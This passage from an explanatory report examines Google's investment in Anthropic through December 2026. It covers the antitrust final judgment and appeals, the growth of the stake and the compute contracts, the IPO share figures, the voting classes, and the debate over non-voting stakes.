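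Mehta was willing to regulate Google's conduct in AI where it resembled the conduct he had found illegal. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which he entered on 5 December, bars Google from paying phone makers or carriers on condition that they refuse to carry another company's generative AI product. Google therefore cannot pay Samsung to keep Claude off its phones. Mehta declined Google's request for looser rules on AI products, May (2025) reports in *US judge enters final judgment in DOJ search monopolization suit against Google*. The judgment also sets up a committee of technical experts to monitor compliance, with the power to inspect Google's documents and interview its staff. Monitoring Google's investments is not part of the committee's job, because Mehta had left investments out of the judgment.

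### The appeals

By May 2026 the case was before the federal appeals court in Washington. In its brief, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists the rulings under review as the 2024 decision that Google broke the law, the September 2025 remedies opinion, and the final judgment with its accompanying opinion. One critical issue is whether Google may keep paying to be the default search engine, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief*.

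The appeals are very unlikely to force Google to sell its stake in Anthropic. The plaintiffs withdrew that demand before the remedies hearing, so Mehta never ruled on it and the appeals court has no decision about it to reverse. The appeals could in principle revive the notification requirement, because Mehta rejected it in an opinion now under review, but it would apply only to new deals unless the plaintiffs rewrote it. If the appeals court overturned the finding that Google broke the law, there would be no basis for any remedy.

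The government could still challenge the stake in a separate case under the ordinary merger laws. In its revised proposal, it expressly reserved the right to investigate Google's investments under those laws, and Mehta did not decide whether the Anthropic stake was lawful.

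## How the stake grew, 2025 to December 2026

Google and Anthropic kept the size of Google's stake secret until March 2025, when The New York Times published figures from court documents. According to Data Center Dynamics' summary of the filings, Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could own no more than 15%. It had invested more than $3 billion and was due to pay the $750 million instalment on the 2023 notes that September.

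Google had therefore invested at least $1.2 billion more than the known 2023 deals account for. Those deals came to $1.8 billion, made up of the $550 million it had reportedly invested by October 2023 and the $1.25 billion it had since paid on the notes. Most of the rest was probably the new investment of more than $1 billion that the Financial Times reported in January 2025.

The ownership cap is looser than it first appeared. Anthropic's 2026 filings set it at 14.99% and let Google waive it, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), a newsletter article on the company's contracts. If the cap stops some of Google's money from becoming shares, that money stays in Anthropic as an interest-free note, so Google can finance Anthropic beyond the cap.

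### New chips and new money

On 23 October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would expand its use of Google's TPUs to as many as one million chips. It valued the agreement at tens of billions of dollars and expected it to provide more than a gigawatt of computing capacity, measured by electricity use, in 2026. The 2023 cloud contract was reportedly worth about $3 billion over four years.

Google made its largest investment so far in March 2026. It bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. The additional money depends on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months and on conditions in certain computing agreements with third parties. Google can defer the part tied to revenue targets. According to Zinner, Anthropic says it has historically exceeded those targets, and it had drawn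 none of the $20 billion by 30 June.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. This would fit the filing's figure of $20 billion remaining if Google had already supplied $10 billion by then. In that case Google would have invested $20 billion in 2026 and at least $3.75 billion before it, close to the $23 billion total reported just before the listing. But this is an inference, and the $30 billion might instead include the $10 billion share purchase.

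A revenue target appears to give Google little influence over Anthropic. Anthropic already had a reason to grow quickly, and the target does not let Google approve or reject particular plans. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the contracts it published, so outsiders can't judge how likely it is to miss one. Anthropic also had other money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as showing $131 billion on hand.

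Anthropic also kept adding suppliers. Anthropic (2026) said in its May 2026 funding announcement that it had signed agreements with Google and the chip company Broadcom for five gigawatts of next-generation TPU capacity. It had also arranged up to five gigawatts with Amazon, which remained its primary cloud provider, and access to graphics chips from SpaceX.

### The listing

Anthropic filed publicly for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026. It set the price at $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. Google bought $10 billion of non-voting Class N stock at the same price, the full amount its option allowed. The purchase was part of a $26 billion private sale that also included Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an affiliate of the chipmaker TSMC.

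This purchase brought forward money that Google had already promised. It halved the financing Anthropic could still request from Google, from $20 billion to $10 billion (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Anthropic received the cash at once and no longer had to meet conditions for it. Anthropic expects to keep roughly $117 billion from the listing and the private sale, so a threat to withhold the remaining $10 billion would matter much less than it might have in 2023.

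The final prospectus puts Google's stake in Anthropic at 13.4%, all in Class N stock (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO*, 2026). A preliminary filing had projected 13.7%, assuming a share price of $74 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). At the actual price of $83, $10 billion bought about 120 million shares instead of about 135 million. Anthropic also sold 155 million more new shares to the public than it had planned, which diluted the other shareholders.

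Even 13.4% is slightly too high now, because it leaves out 147 million extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the banks had bought them all, which reduces Google's stake to about 13.25%.

Google's 1.77 billion shares were worth about $147 billion at the offer price. Google had invested about $33 billion in total, $23 billion before the listing and $10 billion in it, so its paper gain was about $114 billion. All of that gain came from the earlier $23 billion, which had grown nearly sixfold to about $137 billion. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, the whole holding was worth about $157 billion.

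How much of this came from the $2 billion of notes agreed in 2023 depends on the price at which they converted to shares. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives prices of about $2.09 and $5.05 for Amazon's notes but none for Google's, and Anthropic redacted several conversion prices in its published contracts. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026), Google's notes had all converted by the end of September 2026, since Amazon held every note still outstanding at that point.

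Google's percentage stake in Anthropic barely changed between March 2025 and the listing, although its total investment grew roughly tenfold. Unconverted notes may be counted differently in the two percentages, but much of the new money seems to have gone into keeping Google's share steady while Anthropic sold stock to other investors.

### What Anthropic owes Google, and what Google sells for it

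Anthropic has committed to spend far more with Google than Google has invested in it. Lichtenberg reports that the final prospectus puts the minimum at about $121.3 billion from April 2026 to July 2033, which Anthropic owes even if it uses less computing. The first public filing put the minimum at about $114.5 billion. The higher figure appeared a week later in an amended version, covered in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

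The new minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year, 22 times the reported average under the 2023 contract. In total, it comes to about $3.70 of future spending for every dollar Google has invested, compared with $1.50 in the 2023 deal. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the yearly average equals about 4% of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it has to pay the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. It can end the contract only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the problem. Anthropic pays Google only as Google delivers the capacity. Anthropic has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity from Google and other providers for an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion, with delivery between 2028 and 2031.

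These contracts make it very expensive for Anthropic to leave Google, but Google isn't its only supplier. Anthropic has also promised at least $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, so Google's share of the three minimum commitments is about 44%. Anthropic's commitments to all suppliers total roughly $900 billion. The CMA's 2024 point that Anthropic had several sources of computing therefore still holds. However, Anthropic needs so much capacity that it may struggle to replace even one large supplier quickly, and it would still have to pay Google if it moved its work elsewhere.

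Google also sells Claude to its cloud customers, as do Amazon and Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 47% in 2025 and about 44% in the first nine months of 2026, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic's revenue for those nine months was $33.2 billion, so sales through all three companies together came to about $14.6 billion.

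Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts of interest are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It says the cloud companies might put their own computing needs, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested", ahead of Anthropic's. They might also learn things about Anthropic's operations that help their own models compete.

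Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings do not show that Google has held back chips or used Anthropic's information. But Anthropic also describes access that the cloud companies already have, stating that the sales arrangements give them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate". FTC staff had described similar access in January 2025 without naming the provider. The prospectus confirms that Google, which sells Gemini to many of the same businesses, can see some of Anthropic's commercial terms.

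### Who has the votes

Anthropic's shares now fall into five classes, which separate the right to vote from the right to profits.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| A | Ordinary shareholders, including the public | Yes | The other 49.9% |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of seven directors |
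| N | Google, Amazon and other partners | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can fill those seats even if every ordinary shareholder opposes them. Zinner reports that the Trust has had the right to elect a majority of the board since February 2026. But by Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, and it would come to run the company only once enough founders had left. Google has no formal role in any of these decisions.

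Google's lack of votes also affects what investors learn about its stake. The sections of a prospectus on principal shareholders and related-party dealings depend on who holds voting stock, so Google falls outside both, as Cape Fear Advisors points out, despite owning 13.4% of Anthropic. Alphabet's 2026 filings refer to Anthropic only as "a private company".

Google's Class N shares would generally become voting Class A shares if it sold them to outsiders. Anthropic has about 13.4 billion shares in total. Subtracting Google's and Amazon's shares, and those the other partners bought at the listing, leaves at most 9.5 billion in Class A. If Google sold its entire stake to outsiders, those shares would make up about 16% of the enlarged Class A and carry roughly 8% of the general vote. The founders would still hold 50.1% of that vote.

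A large sale would matter more for the share price. Google owns more than one and a half times as many shares as Anthropic sold in its public offering, so even the expectation of a quick sale could push the price down. A lower price would make new shares less useful to Anthropic for raising money or paying staff. It would also reduce the value of Google's own holding, so the threat would be expensive to carry out.

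### The argument over non-voting stakes

Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's study of these partnerships when she chaired the agency, criticised the stakes again in the week of the listing. According to Lichtenberg, she told the news site Axios that they create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Anthropic's prospectus supports her claim that conflicts exist, but that does not establish whether they have harmed Anthropic or its customers.

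The case for non-voting stakes is that they let a company take a competitor's money without giving the competitor a say in how it is run. Lichtenberg compares the arrangement to Microsoft's 1997 rescue of its rival Apple, when Microsoft bought $150 million of non-voting stock. Non-voting shares also make it easier to take money from several rivals at once. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all own part of Anthropic, and none has to worry that another will outvote it.

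This is a good answer to the fear that Google will direct Anthropic through its shares. It doesn't fully answer Khan, because Google would have conflicting interests even if it had no influence over Anthropic. Suppose a customer brings $100 of profit to whichever company wins it. If Gemini takes that customer from Claude, Google earns $100 but loses its claim on about $13 of Anthropic's profit, so the win is worth about $87. Google may also lose some cloud and marketplace income. It still has a strong reason to compete, but a slightly weaker one than it would have without the stake.

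Judge Mehta rejected the prior notification rule in September 2025. Under that rule, Google would have had to report both of its $10 billion purchases in 2026 to US authorities at least 30 days beforehand, and perhaps the larger computing contracts as well. The first purchase came eleven months after Mehta doubted that such a rule would ever harm Anthropic.

Since the 2024 decision by Britain's CMA, Google's notes have become shares and Anthropic's spending commitment has grown many times over. Google still has no voting rights, so a new CMA inquiry would probably focus on the computing contract and on sales through Google's cloud.
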